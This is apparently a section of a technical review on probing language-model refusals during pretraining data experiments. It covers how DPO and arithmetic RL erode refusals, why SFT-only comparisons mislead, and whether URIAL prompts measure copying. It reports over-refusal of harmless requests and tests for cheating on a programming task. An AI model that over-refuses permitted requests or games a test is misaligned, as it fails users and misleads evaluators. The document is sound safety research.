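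$$P(c) = \big[R(\theta_c^{\text{next}}) - R(\theta_{\text{web}}^{\text{next}})\big] - \big[R(\theta_c^{\text{SFT}}) - R(\theta_{\text{web}}^{\text{SFT}})\big]$$

so the 8.2 points consist of the 6.9 by which the safety branch finished ahead and the 1.3 by which it started behind. Because it started behind, a head start can't explain why it finished ahead.

The results also vary a lot around the average. XSTest accounts for two-thirds of the total protection, and the 16.2-point difference there is about 32 requests. On AdvBench, which contains the most familiar kind of harmful request, the two branches differ by only 3.3 points.

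After SFT, the web and safety branches were within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The evidence that all six branches matched is a little weaker. No branch differed significantly from the safety branch in refusal, but three seeds per branch are too few to detect small differences. A joint test across all six branches gave an F statistic of 3.3 after SFT, just above the usual significance threshold of about 3.1, and 16.4 after DPO. The branches were therefore probably not identical after SFT, but DPO moved them much further apart.

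### Why training for helpfulness removes refusals

With $y^+$ as the preferred answer and $y^-$ as the other, the gradient of the DPO loss shows what each training pair does to the weights:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbf{E}\big[w\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)\big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta(y^-) - \Delta(y^+))\big)$$

Each step moves against this gradient, which makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. The weight $w$ starts at one half for every pair and shrinks as the model learns to favour the preferred answer.

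In a dataset about helpfulness, the preferred answer will usually engage with the request rather than refuse it. The model uses the same weights for harmful requests, so training it to engage can affect how it responds to those too. DPO's frozen copy of the model does little to prevent this, because the loss compares the two models only on the training pairs. As with benign fine-tuning, the model would probably first start answering the harmful requests it had only narrowly refused.

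The update was small by most measures. It changed each layer's weights by about 0.17% on average, and both branches still ranked the preferred answer higher in only about half of the held-out pairs, which is chance level. So DPO removed about a third of the web branch's refusals while teaching it very little about the preferences in the data.

Other studies also found that preference tuning reduced safety, but by far less than Lu and colleagues reported. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), preference tuning on the Tülu 3 data lowered average safety only slightly compared with the SFT model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the released stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models and found that DPO increased the share of unsafe answers in both the ordinary assistant and the reasoning version. Between SFT and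 the end of training, the ordinary assistant's share of unsafe answers rose from 4.8% to 9.8% on one benchmark and from 3.0% to 3.9% on another.

UltraFeedback itself seems to have less effect on a model's opinions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on subjects such as immigration and abortion. SFT largely set those positions, and preference tuning on UltraFeedback changed them little. The researchers think this is because the two answers in a pair usually take similar positions, so the data provides no signal for changing the model's. However, DPO lowered the share of neutral answers by 10 to 13 points on the three subjects they report in detail. This may be a mild form of the same push towards engaging with a request.

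### What the window has to contain, and when

Lu and colleagues suggest that refusals are harder to remove when the model has learned them alongside harmful scenarios and critiques of bad answers. Practice with refusal phrases alone does not explain the safety text's effect, because a keyword search found more of these phrases in the normative text, which gave no consistent protection. The safety branch also did not resist DPO by changing less, since the weights of both branches moved by almost exactly the same amount.

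The synthetic education branch is a problem for this explanation. Textbook-style text presumably contains few harmful scenarios or critiques, yet after DPO this branch's refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety branch's. It helped little on AdvBench, so the researchers call its protection partial. But the safety branch's advantage on AdvBench was also small, and its largest gain was on XSTest, where synthetic education also did well. Some of the benefit may come from clean, explanatory prose rather than safety content.

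Ordinary web text also helped a little. A seventh model went straight from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to SFT, with no final window, and lost 37.8 points during DPO. Continuing on web text reduced that drop to 32.2 points, and continuing on safety text reduced it to 24.0.

The position of the text in training mattered as much as its content. The researchers trained two more branches on 500 million tokens of DCLM text and 500 million tokens of safety text, in opposite orders.

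| Order | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest | Average points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 | 20.9 |
| Safety text, then DCLM | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 35.9 |

Both branches were trained on the same text, but the one trained on the safety text first lost 15 points more. It did no better than the branches with no safety text, so 500 million tokens of web pages were enough to remove the benefit. Developers who mix safety text into early pretraining and then finish with mathematics, code and general web pages may lose the benefit in the same way.

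Earlier experiments on timing are only loosely consistent with this result. Sam and colleagues varied when the safety data started, but every model that received it kept receiving it until the end of pretraining, so their comparison can't show whether the data has to come last. Minder and colleagues' early model, which was trained on reflections only before midtraining, resisted jailbreaks less well than their late model but did much better on moral dilemmas. The order of the training text may therefore affect refusals and values differently.

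### Reinforcement learning, other preferences and another model

Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison between the web and safety branches with several changes to the later stage. For the reinforcement learning runs, they used GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its SFT version. The two tasks were finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

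| Model and later stage | Web branch loses | Safety branch loses | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |
| OLMo, DPO on votes by Chatbot Arena users | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| OLMo, reinforcement learning on common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
| OLMo, reinforcement learning on Countdown | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| Pythia, DPO on UltraFeedback | 25.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 |

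The arithmetic runs are the cleanest of these tests. Both branches learned the tasks equally well, reaching about 59% accuracy on common divisors and 40% on Countdown, so learning less does not explain why the safety branch kept its refusals. Arithmetic problems contain nothing about whether to help people, yet training on them removed refusals. Maini and colleagues had already seen this effect when fine-tuning on school mathematics.

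The Chatbot Arena run was shorter than the UltraFeedback run (about 160 training steps versus 469) and removed much less. In both DPO runs on OLMo, though, the safety text prevented about a quarter of the web branch's loss.

The largest result is Pythia's, but there the two branches switched rank instead of matching and then diverging. After SFT, the web branch refused 84.3% of harmful requests and the safety branch 79.6%. After DPO, the figures were 59.0% and 69.1%. The SFT results alone would mislead a team choosing between datasets more than a tie would, because they favor the branch that refused less after DPO.

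Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about reinforcement learning. They studied Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics or code with automatically checked answers, and found that the models stayed about as safe as before or became safer. They also offer a theoretical reason. Suppose a model answers a request $x$ by choosing one of several paths $r$, and $g_x(r)$ is the chance that a path earns the reward. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model, the best possible policy is

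$$p^*(r\mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)\,e^{g_x(r)/\beta}$$

No path earns an arithmetic reward on a harmful request, so the exponential is the same for every path and the model's behaviour should not change.

This assumes that training finds the best policy separately for every request. In practice, training applies the reward and penalty only to the arithmetic problems, but the resulting weight changes can affect other requests. Lu and colleagues' small models also had to learn common divisors almost from scratch, which probably changed them more than extra practice changed the Qwen models. The two teams also measured different things. Cho and colleagues scored how harmful the answers were, and a model can refuse less often without giving more harmful answers.

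### An effect that fades with longer pretraining

The researchers repeated the DPO comparison from later OLMo checkpoints, keeping the window at 500 million tokens.

| Pretraining before the window | Window as a share of it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | About 0.5 |

The first figure differs from 8.2 because these results include the overlapping BeaverTails requests. The 3.0 figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, so the true value could easily be zero.

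Lu and colleagues conclude that protection depends on the window's size relative to earlier training. They support this by shortening the window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint. A window of 50 million tokens, or 0.1% of earlier training, still had a clear effect, while one of 5 million tokens had almost none. But shortening the window also reduces the absolute amount of safety text. And a 0.1% window has a clear effect from the early checkpoint but an uncertain one from the later checkpoint, so relative size can't be the whole explanation.

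A second possibility is that longer-trained models lose fewer refusals during DPO, which would leave fewer for a final window to preserve. At 49 billion tokens, the web branch lost 51.9 points on XSTest, so it refused at most 48.1% of those requests after DPO, while the web branch from the 4-trillion-token checkpoint still refused 84.7%.

Testing a 1% window at full scale would help separate these explanations. For a model trained on 4 trillion tokens, the window would be 40 billion tokens, less than half the length of Olmo 3's midtraining. Until someone runs that test, the result applies most directly to small models early in training. Data ablations often use such models, so a team could easily see this effect in its experiments but not in the model it releases.

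Repeating the window training would take much less compute, around ten GPU-hours at this size by a rough calculation. The three seeds do not cover chance differences in that training. The Pythia models and a version of the safety branch trained for a single pass over its text come from separate training runs, and the results from both are consistent with the main result. A fluke is therefore unlikely, but the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

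### Keeping refusals without becoming much safer

The safety branch also kept more of its refusals of harmless requests. On the harmless and borderline requests in the OR-Bench test set, it kept 13.5 points more of its refusals than the web branch did, compared with 11.3 points more on the harmful requests. The pattern appeared with both a keyword search and a trained classifier. The final window therefore seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to tell which requests to refuse.

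This increase in over-refusal may be avoidable. In the Pythia models, the two branches had almost the same over-refusal rate after DPO, at 37.8% and 37.7%, even though the safety branch refused far more harmful requests. Lu and colleagues don't explain why the two model families differ.

The benefit is also less certain than the refusal rates suggest. The OLMo branches differed at most weakly in how harmful a classifier rated their answers. When a 1-billion-parameter model stops refusing, its answers may often be vague, wrong or off topic. A team that measured attack success rate (ASR) could have concluded that the branches were roughly equal both before and after DPO.

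The safety branch scored slightly lower on general ability, by an average of 0.9 points across four tests, and most of this gap was already there after SFT. Tests of flattery and personality showed no stable difference. The experiment therefore provides evidence that the final window has a lasting effect on refusals, but little evidence about its effect on a model's values.

### Why an equal score after SFT may not be enough

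Lu and colleagues' results support a short argument against using SFT alone to compare checkpoints:

1. A probe that ends with SFT measures only the refusal rate at that point, $R(\theta^{\text{SFT}})$.
2. If the model then goes through another stage, its users meet a refusal rate of $R(\theta^{\text{SFT}}) - E$.
3. Two checkpoints with the same refusal rate after SFT can have a different $E$.
4. So the probe can call two checkpoints equal that the next stage will separate.

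The conclusion follows from these steps and depends most on the third. The OLMo branches are direct evidence for that step, and work on other skills shows that the pattern isn't limited to refusals. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that high scores after SFT did not reliably predict results after reinforcement learning. In one comparison, SFT on more varied data gave scores about 5% lower at first but nearly 6% higher in the end.

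Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) ran a closely similar experiment without safety data in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained 135-million-parameter models on web text, trained them on music data until they stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. For some models, the pretraining data also included part or all of the music data. Right after the music training, all the models predicted music almost equally well, but those with more music data in pretraining lost less of that ability during the chemistry training. The advantage remained when the total amount of music data was the same for every model. Broader tests, including some with 1-billion-parameter models and instruction data, gave similar results.

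Their explanation uses a simplified linear network. Such a network learns a feature only if the feature is strong enough in the training data. If a feature has strength $\beta$ in the music data, and music makes up a share $\alpha$ of pretraining, its effective strength during pretraining is

$$\alpha\beta$$

which can pass the threshold even when $\alpha$ is small. A model that has learned features specific to music can build on them later. One that has not must adapt features it also uses for other text, and training on chemistry then overwrites those.

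The order experiment doesn't fit the same explanation for refusals, in which the safety text would create features that SFT builds on and that ordinary preference pairs rarely change. In the linear network, general text doesn't change the specialised features, so safety text followed by web text should still protect refusals. In OLMo it did not. Feng and colleagues also mixed in the same data that they used in the second stage, whereas the safety text was different from the SFT data, and they did not test preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

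Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, found another difference that appeared only after fine-tuning. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on data that included 0.1% to 5% chemistry, music or mathematical proofs. At the end of pretraining, these models predicted general text about as well as a model trained without the specialist data. After fine-tuning on that same data, they had lost less general knowledge than the other model had. Baek and colleagues' explanation is that a model that has already learned some chemistry needs to change less to learn the rest. That can't explain the OLMo result, because DPO changed both branches by the same amount.

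### The Gemini comparison

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal report from 2026, seems to suggest the opposite. An interpretability team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only SFT, and compared them with the finished products. The team tested the models for alignment dilemmas, unsafe answers, over-refusal and cheating on a programming task, and also checked their answers to 50,000 real user prompts. The SFT-only models' results were "remarkably similar" to those of the finished products. The team had not expected this, and warns that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

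Both findings can be true because they compare different things. Google DeepMind compared the same pretrained model with and without the later stages, so its result is that the net change, or $E$, was small for two models. Lu and colleagues compared $E$ between models with different pretraining. The two are connected, though. If the later stages never change any checkpoint's refusal rate by more than $\varepsilon$, then

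$$|P| \le 2\varepsilon$$

and a probe that ends with SFT will miss very little. Google DeepMind's result suggests that Gemini's developers may be in this position. To be sure, they would have to run the later stages on checkpoints with different pretraining data, since the report covers only one pretrained version of each model.

$E$ is probably smaller in Gemini than in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo branch. Gemini was presumably pretrained for far longer, and OLMo kept many more refusals after 4 trillion tokens than after 49 billion. A commercial developer also has good reason to include safety in its later stages, whereas Lu and colleagues' later stages had no safety goal. A small net change can still include larger changes in opposite directions at individual stages. In the Olmo 3 models that Latif and colleagues tested, for example, DPO raised the share of unsafe answers, and reinforcement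 learning then lowered it on one of the two benchmarks.

Google DeepMind credits the Gemini result to the combination of pretraining and SFT, and its experiment can't separate the two, so the result also doesn't show that pretraining data is unimportant. In a follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, the same team reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly.

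### Adding the next stage to the probe

A team that plans to use preference tuning can include it in the probe, ideally in the same version it will use for the product. UltraFeedback contains little data that helps maintain refusals, so DPO on it tests how easily a checkpoint loses refusals more than it predicts how many the product will lose. Tice and colleagues' recipe had about 26,000 safety pairs in its preference data. If the team's planned data includes pairs like these, a checkpoint that loses many refusals after DPO on UltraFeedback may lose few in the product's training.

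If the team doesn't know what training will come next, for example because it is releasing the weights, a short stage on ordinary preferences is a reasonable stand-in. The Chatbot Arena run needed only about 20,000 pairs, and the two branches ranked in the same order for every seed. But the gap was only 2.3 points, so a single run of each branch would be weak evidence.

The refusal rate after SFT should appear next to the final one, because erosion alone can mislead. A checkpoint that refuses nothing after SFT has zero erosion because its refusal rate can't fall. Refusals of harmless requests need the same before-and-after comparison. In the OLMo experiment, that comparison showed that an apparent improvement in protection against harmful requests was a more general tendency to refuse.

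## URIAL: reading a base model through a prompt

Each training stage added to a probe takes more compute and adds data that may favour one checkpoint over another. In-context alignment skips training and instead prompts the model with instructions and example conversations. The standard prompt is URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment"), which a team mostly from the Allen Institute published in December 2023. With it, a base model can score almost as well on safety as a finished assistant, but it is hard to tell how much of the score comes from the checkpoint and how much from the examples.

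### Where a base model and its assistant differ

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of words. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 requests, always taking the likeliest token, and then went through each answer one token at a time. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and looked up where the tuned model's next token came in the base model's ranking. For a request $q$ and an answer $o$, the rank of the token at position $t$ is

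$$\eta_t = 1 + \#\{v : P_{\text{base}}(v \mid q, o_{<t}) > P_{\text{base}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\}$$

where $v$ can be any token in the vocabulary. A rank of 1 means that the base model would have chosen the same token.

For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of tokens had rank 1 and 92.2% were in the top three. Across three pairs of models, 5% to 8% of tokens fell outside the top three. These were mostly stylistic words, such as "Hello", "However" and "Remember", and words that begin an apology or a refusal. The base and tuned models differed most at the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a base model to write in the style of an assistant, and that a good prompt might achieve the same thing.

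This token agreement is persuasive for factual answers, but less so for safety. At every position, the base model is given the tuned model's earlier words. Once an answer opens with "I cannot", almost any language model will continue the refusal, so the later tokens count as agreement. The first few tokens usually determine whether the model refuses, and the two models differ most there. A base model could agree with 95% of the tokens in a refusal and still comply with the request when it writes the answer itself.

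### The prompt and its safety scores

URIAL begins with a short system message that introduces a list of conversations between a human and a helpful, respectful and honest assistant. The message rules out harmful or illegal content and allows the assistant to decline controversial topics. Three fixed examples follow. In one, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant sympathises, declines, and suggests talking to someone or reporting the theft. The other two cover how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and types of renewable energy. All three answers open with a greeting. Headings mark each question and answer, and the tester cuts off the model's output at the marker that closes an answer. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

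Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. ChatGPT rated the models' answers to 200 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (least safe) to 5 (safest).

| Base model | Question with labels only | URIAL, 3 examples | URIAL, 8 examples | Tuned models built on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.57 | 4.29 | 4.97 | 4.60 (Vicuna), 5.00 (Llama 2 Chat) |
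| Mistral 7B | Not given | 4.92 | 5.00 | 4.75 (Mistral Instruct) |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.50 | 4.96 | Not given | 5.00 (Llama 2 Chat) |

The prompt made Mistral 7B safer than its official assistant, which had only SFT. It left both Llama models slightly less safe than Llama 2 Chat, which had reinforcement learning from human feedback as well as SFT. The eight-example version of the prompt, which includes a second safety example, closed nearly all of the gap for Llama 2 7B.

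Most of the scores are so close to 5 that they barely distinguish the models. A prompt can therefore hide differences between checkpoints, as safety tuning did in Maini and colleagues' experiment.

Lin and colleagues also proposed using URIAL to check models frequently during pretraining and to compare base models more fairly, since official assistants differ in their tuning as well as their pretraining. The second use is close to what a team comparing datasets needs, but the paper's experiments did not test it because they compared each base model with its own assistants. Testing it would require scoring several checkpoints with the prompt, giving them all the same tuning, scoring them again, and comparing the two rankings.

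### Taking the prompt apart

In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the base Llama 2 models with parts of the URIAL prompt removed or replaced. GPT-4o rated the answers to 100 harmful requests, again from 1 to 5.

| Prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 2.12 | 2.28 | 2.16 |
| Labels only | 1.47 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Labels and system message | 3.19 | 3.78 | 4.43 |
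| Labels and examples | 4.75 | 4.81 | 4.97 |
| Full prompt | 4.97 | 4.95 | 5.00 |
| Full prompt, with GPT-4's answers in the examples | 3.50 | 3.84 | 4.92 |
| The same, plus one refusing sentence | 3.88 | 4.36 | 4.93 |

Adding only the labels made the models less safe. A base model given a bare harmful question often repeats itself or writes nonsense, which does little harm. The labels get it to answer, and some of those answers help with the request.

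The last two rows show the effect of changing the example answers. Huang and colleagues kept the three questions but replaced URIAL's answers with GPT-4's. Like URIAL's, GPT-4's answer to the torture question discourages violence and offers advice, but it lacks an explicit statement that the model cannot help. With GPT-4's answers in the prompt, the 7B model got the lowest possible rating on 32 of the 100 requests, compared with none for the original prompt. Adding "However, I cannot assist with that request." to GPT-4's answer recovered about a quarter of the lost safety for the 7B model and nearly half for the 13B model. The rest of the loss must come from other differences between the two sets of answers.

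The choice of answers also changes the gap between the models' scores. The 7B and 70B models are 0.03 points apart with URIAL's own answers and 1.42 apart with GPT-4's. The explicit refusal in URIAL raises the weaker model's score almost to the maximum, which hides how much that model depends on the example. A team that wants to tell checkpoints apart may therefore learn more from a prompt that produces lower scores.

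The labels can also affect the safety score. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-4's answers and switched from Markdown headings to chat markers, the 7B model's safety score fell from 3.50 to 2.75, while the 13B model's barely changed. They conclude that changing the labels has little effect, which is true of their average across six measures of quality. In a data comparison, the same switch could change the gap between two checkpoints.

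As with completion prompts, scores from different studies are hard to compare. Llama 2 7B scored 4.29 with the three-example prompt in the original study and 4.97 in this one, which used a later version of the prompt, a different judge and half as many harmful requests.

### Choosing the examples

Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, replaced hand-picked examples with a measured choice. They defined an example's "value impact" as the average change it makes to a judge's score. If $s(q)$ is the score of the model's answer to request $q$ without the example, and $s(q,c)$ is the score with example $c$ in the prompt, then over a set of requests $Q$

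$$\bar\delta_c = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\big[s(q,c) - s(q)\big]$$

The candidate examples came from UltraChat, a set of ordinary chatbot conversations, and SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. The 20 best examples from UltraChat raised safety by an average of 0.08 points, and the 20 best from SORRY-Bench raised it by 1.93. The gain rose to 2.19 when GPT-4o rewrote the SORRY-Bench answers to refuse and then offer useful information. Rewriting them to be longer, friendlier or more clearly structured cut the gain to 0.31 or less. The gain in safety therefore depends heavily on how the example's answer is written, even when the question is about something harmful.

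One of their examples suggests that a refusal can raise the safety score without concerning harm. A user asks how to opt out of cookies from a particular website, and the answer opens by saying that the assistant is "not able to access" that information. This example raised the score by 0.59 points, about 30% of the gain from the best safety example. Because the question is harmless, the model had little to learn from it about which requests to refuse, but this is only one example.

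The *RIDE* method then searches for the combination of examples that works best. This makes sense for someone who wants to use a base model as an assistant, but it is risky when comparing checkpoints, because examples chosen for their effect on one checkpoint may suit it better than the others, just as a tuning recipe can. A team could avoid this by choosing the examples on a model outside the comparison and using the same ones for every checkpoint.

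### The gap to fine-tuning

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested how well URIAL substitutes for tuning on ordinary requests. It used MT-Bench, a set of two-part conversations that a judge scores from 1 to 10. Base models with URIAL usually scored lower than the official assistants, and the gap was large for some of the strongest models. Llama 3 70B scored 6.40 with the prompt and 8.74 after tuning. The base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 with the prompt, compared with 8.99 for the finished model.

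Much of the gap came from the second turn of each conversation. URIAL's examples each contain only one question, and with a newer version of Mistral 7B than Lin and colleagues used, the prompt made second answers slightly worse than using no prompt. Adding a second turn to the examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-answer score from 5.31 to 6.44. Anyone testing harmful requests that build up over several turns would need multi-turn examples.

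Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples, in sets ranging from 3 to 4,000. With high-quality data, the two methods scored almost the same on first answers, but fine-tuning was clearly better on second answers. They suggest that prompting makes the model fit the style of the examples too closely. They did not measure safety, but a refusal learned from a prompt could have the same weakness on second answers.

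The decoding method matters more for a base model than for a tuned one. URIAL always picks the most likely token and applies a repetition penalty, which makes words already used less likely. With these settings, Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first answers without examples and 7.00 with them. More random sampling hurt the base model badly but hardly affected the official assistant. In vLLM, the software behind the published URIAL scripts, the repetition penalty also applies to words in the prompt. This makes the exact wording of the refusal example less likely, which could affect a safety score in a way that a tester might not notice.

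Data ablations most often use small checkpoints, but the evidence that the prompt works is weakest for these models. AI2 Mosaic's URIAL code repository lists MT-Bench scores for several weaker base models. Gemma 2B scored 3.97 and OLMo 7B scored 3.41, compared with 6.67 for the original Mistral 7B. Size isn't the only factor, since Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 5.85 and beat Llama 2 13B. The safety scores from Lin's and Huang's teams come from models with at least 7 billion parameters and far more pretraining than most ablation checkpoints get.

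In Huang's results, adding the examples to the labels and system message raised safety more for smaller models, by 0.57 points for the 70B model, 1.17 for the 13B model and 1.78 for the 7B model. If the trend continues, the score of a 1.7-billion-parameter checkpoint will depend mostly on the examples and on its ability to follow them. That ability improves during pretraining, so a safety score that rises from one checkpoint to the next may only show that the model has become better at using a prompt. The eight-example prompt also takes up 2,026 tokens, which nearly fills the 2,048-token context of an older small model such as Pythia.

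### The same refusals by training and by prompt

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, September 2026) allows a direct comparison of prompting and SFT on safety. Kim and Kim studied why safety-tuned models decline harmless requests such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" They split a typical refusal into the sentence that declines and the reason that follows, then fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests answered with the refusing sentence, the reason, or both.

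They also put the same three kinds of answer into a URIAL prompt. They added two safety examples to the usual three, so that three of the five dealt with harmful requests. They used the same tests for both methods. The table gives the share of 550 harmless requests that each model answered properly. The requests all resemble harmful ones, so a higher share means less over-refusal.

| Answers to harmful examples | Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
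|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing sentence only | SFT | 46% | 54% | 55% | 42% |
| Refusing sentence only | Prompt | 61% | 56% | 52% | Not scored |
| Reason only | SFT | 65% | 68% | 76% | 71% |
| Reason only | Prompt | 83% | 76% | 70% | Not scored |
| Both | SFT | 40% | 48% | 52% | 47% |
| Both | Prompt | 59% | 60% | 47% | Not scored |

For every model, both methods favour the answers that give only a reason. A few prompts could therefore help someone designing refusal data to choose which kind of answer to train on.

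The base models, however, rank in nearly opposite orders under the two methods. Among the three models scored with both, Mistral answers the most harmless requests after SFT and Llama the fewest, whichever kind of refusal the researchers used. With the prompt, Llama beats Mistral by 9 to 13 points for every kind of refusal. Chance in the choice of the 550 requests would typically account for only about three points, so it is unlikely to explain this reversal. Gemma's position is less certain because some of the gaps between it and the other models are only a point or two. When the models are compared in pairs for each kind of refusal, eight of the nine comparisons change direction between methods.

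Kim and Kim were studying refusal data, not ranking base models, and their results don't explain the reversal. The two methods differed in how much they exposed the models to refusals, which made up a fifth of the fine-tuning examples, each used ten times, and three-fifths of the examples in the prompt. A little fine-tuning may affect Llama more than a prompt does, while the opposite may be true of Mistral. These models also come from different companies and differ in much more than their data. Checkpoints from a controlled ablation are more alike, so their rankings might be more consistent across methods. Still, the two methods led to the same conclusion about the refusal examples but ranked the models differently, and a team comparing pretraining data needs the rankings to match.

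Neither method could rank the models on harmful requests. On both test sets, the attack success rate (ASR) of these three models was at most 6% after SFT and 7% with the prompt. A team that tested only harmful requests would have found that the two methods agreed well, because every model looked safe.

Kim and Kim left out the fourth model, Qwen2.5 7B, because it often produced an end-of-text token instead of an answer and could not be scored with the prompt. After SFT, the model behaved normally. Llama 2 70B failed in a similar way in Huang's experiments. Given the system message and plain labels but no examples, it went straight to the opening of the next question in 161 of 200 cases, so the answer was empty after the usual cut. The two smaller Llama models handled the same prompt.

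An empty answer contains nothing harmful, so a tester could mistakenly score these failures as perfectly safe. The failures could also affect some datasets more than others. For example, *Beyond Safe Data* trained a model to stop writing after unsafe text. Because URIAL places a question about torture before every request, such a model might stop early even when the request is harmless. Testers should therefore report each checkpoint's share of empty and broken answers alongside its safety score.

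### Does the prompt measure copying?

The main objection to URIAL as a safety probe is that its prompt contains an example refusal. Base models are very good at continuing patterns, so the refusal rate may mostly measure how readily a checkpoint copies that example rather than what it learned in pretraining.

There is good evidence that models copy answers from the prompt. Kim and Kim show a model's answer to the question "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. When the safety examples contained only refusing sentences, the model wrote "Hello! I'm sorry, but I can't help you with that request", which repeats the answer to the last safety example word for word. The cookie example in *RIDE* and the single sentence in Huang's experiment also suggest that the wording of a refusal has its own effect.

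Zhao and colleagues found something similar for ordinary requests. When they kept only the answers from URIAL's examples, Mistral 7B scored 6.94, almost the same as with the complete examples (6.99). It scored 5.90 with only the questions, which is worse than with no examples. The model seems to learn mainly what an answer should look like. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) built a similar version of URIAL from responses alone and included refusals among its tests.

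But copying can't be the whole explanation. The one-example version of URIAL keeps the system message and the question about renewable energy but drops the refusal. Llama 2 70B still scored 4.88 on safety with this version, compared with 4.96 with three examples. In Huang's experiments, the system message alone raised the 70B model from 1.74 to 4.43, with no examples to copy. It raised the 7B model from 1.47 to only 3.19, so copying is a more serious problem for smaller models.

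The models also refuse selectively. With both parts of the refusal in the prompt, Kim and Kim's models complied with at most 4% of harmful requests but answered between 47% and 60% of harmless ones that sounded similar. A model that copied the refusal regardless of the request would have declined both kinds equally often. The prompt supplies the wording and makes the model more likely to use it, but the checkpoint still has to distinguish the requests that call for it.

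The refusal margin that Guo and colleagues used for chat models helps to separate these two influences. It is the score of the best refusing first token minus the score of the best complying one. As a simplification, suppose that a prompt $p$ adds the same amount $a_c(p)$ to checkpoint $c$'s margin on every request:

$$m_c(x \mid p) = m_c(x) + a_c(p)$$

The objection is that two checkpoints may have different refusal rates only because $a_c(p)$ differs. But if $x_h$ is a harmful request and $x_s$ is a harmless one that sounds like it, then

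$$m_c(x_h \mid p) - m_c(x_s \mid p) = m_c(x_h) - m_c(x_s)$$

and the effect of the prompt cancels. The difference between the two kinds of request therefore says more about the checkpoint than the refusal rate alone. In practice, a refusal example probably does add more to harmful requests than to harmless ones, so the cancellation is only partial.

Much the same objection applies to SFT, because a model fine-tuned on hundreds of refusals may also reuse their wording. But the eventual assistant will also work partly by copying from its tuning data, whereas copying from a test prompt matters only if people will use the base model with that prompt.

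### Controls for copying

The simplest control is to run the same requests without the refusal example. The AI2 Mosaic repository includes a version of the prompt with no refusal, also with three examples and about 1,000 tokens long, so the tester can keep the length roughly constant. The system message should be tested the same way because it gives the assistant permission to decline. Running all four combinations of these two parts, with and without each, shows how much each contributes for each checkpoint. Copying is an unlikely explanation if one dataset looks safest in all four combinations, but if it looks safest only when the prompt contains a refusal, the dataset may just have made the model better at using examples.

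Tice and colleagues avoided the problem in another way by giving their base models a one-line description of an AI and a choice between two actions, with no example to copy. This method works for questions about values but doesn't test whether a model will refuse in its own words.

Varying the examples is another useful check. Lin and colleagues replaced all three on Mistral 7B, and its safety score moved only from 4.92 to 4.93. They took this as evidence that URIAL is robust, but the score was already so close to the maximum of 5 that it could hardly have risen. Huang's results with the 7B and 13B models show how much the answers in the examples can matter when a model isn't already scoring near the maximum. A team could write five or six sets of examples, use each with every checkpoint, and report the ranking for each set. The spread between sets then serves a similar purpose to the spread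 between random seeds in fine-tuning.

One of those sets could include a refusal that has nothing to do with harm, such as the cookie answer from *RIDE*. If a checkpoint declines dangerous requests as often after the cookie example as after the torture example, it is probably responding to the form of the refusal.

URIAL's example answers also share habits unrelated to safety. Each one begins with a greeting, so the tester can count how often each checkpoint greets the user. If one checkpoint refuses more often than another but both greet users equally often, a general difference in copying ability is less likely to explain the gap. If the checkpoint that refuses more also greets users much more often, copying ability may explain part of the gap, and the comparison needs more care. This control takes no extra compute because the answers already exist.

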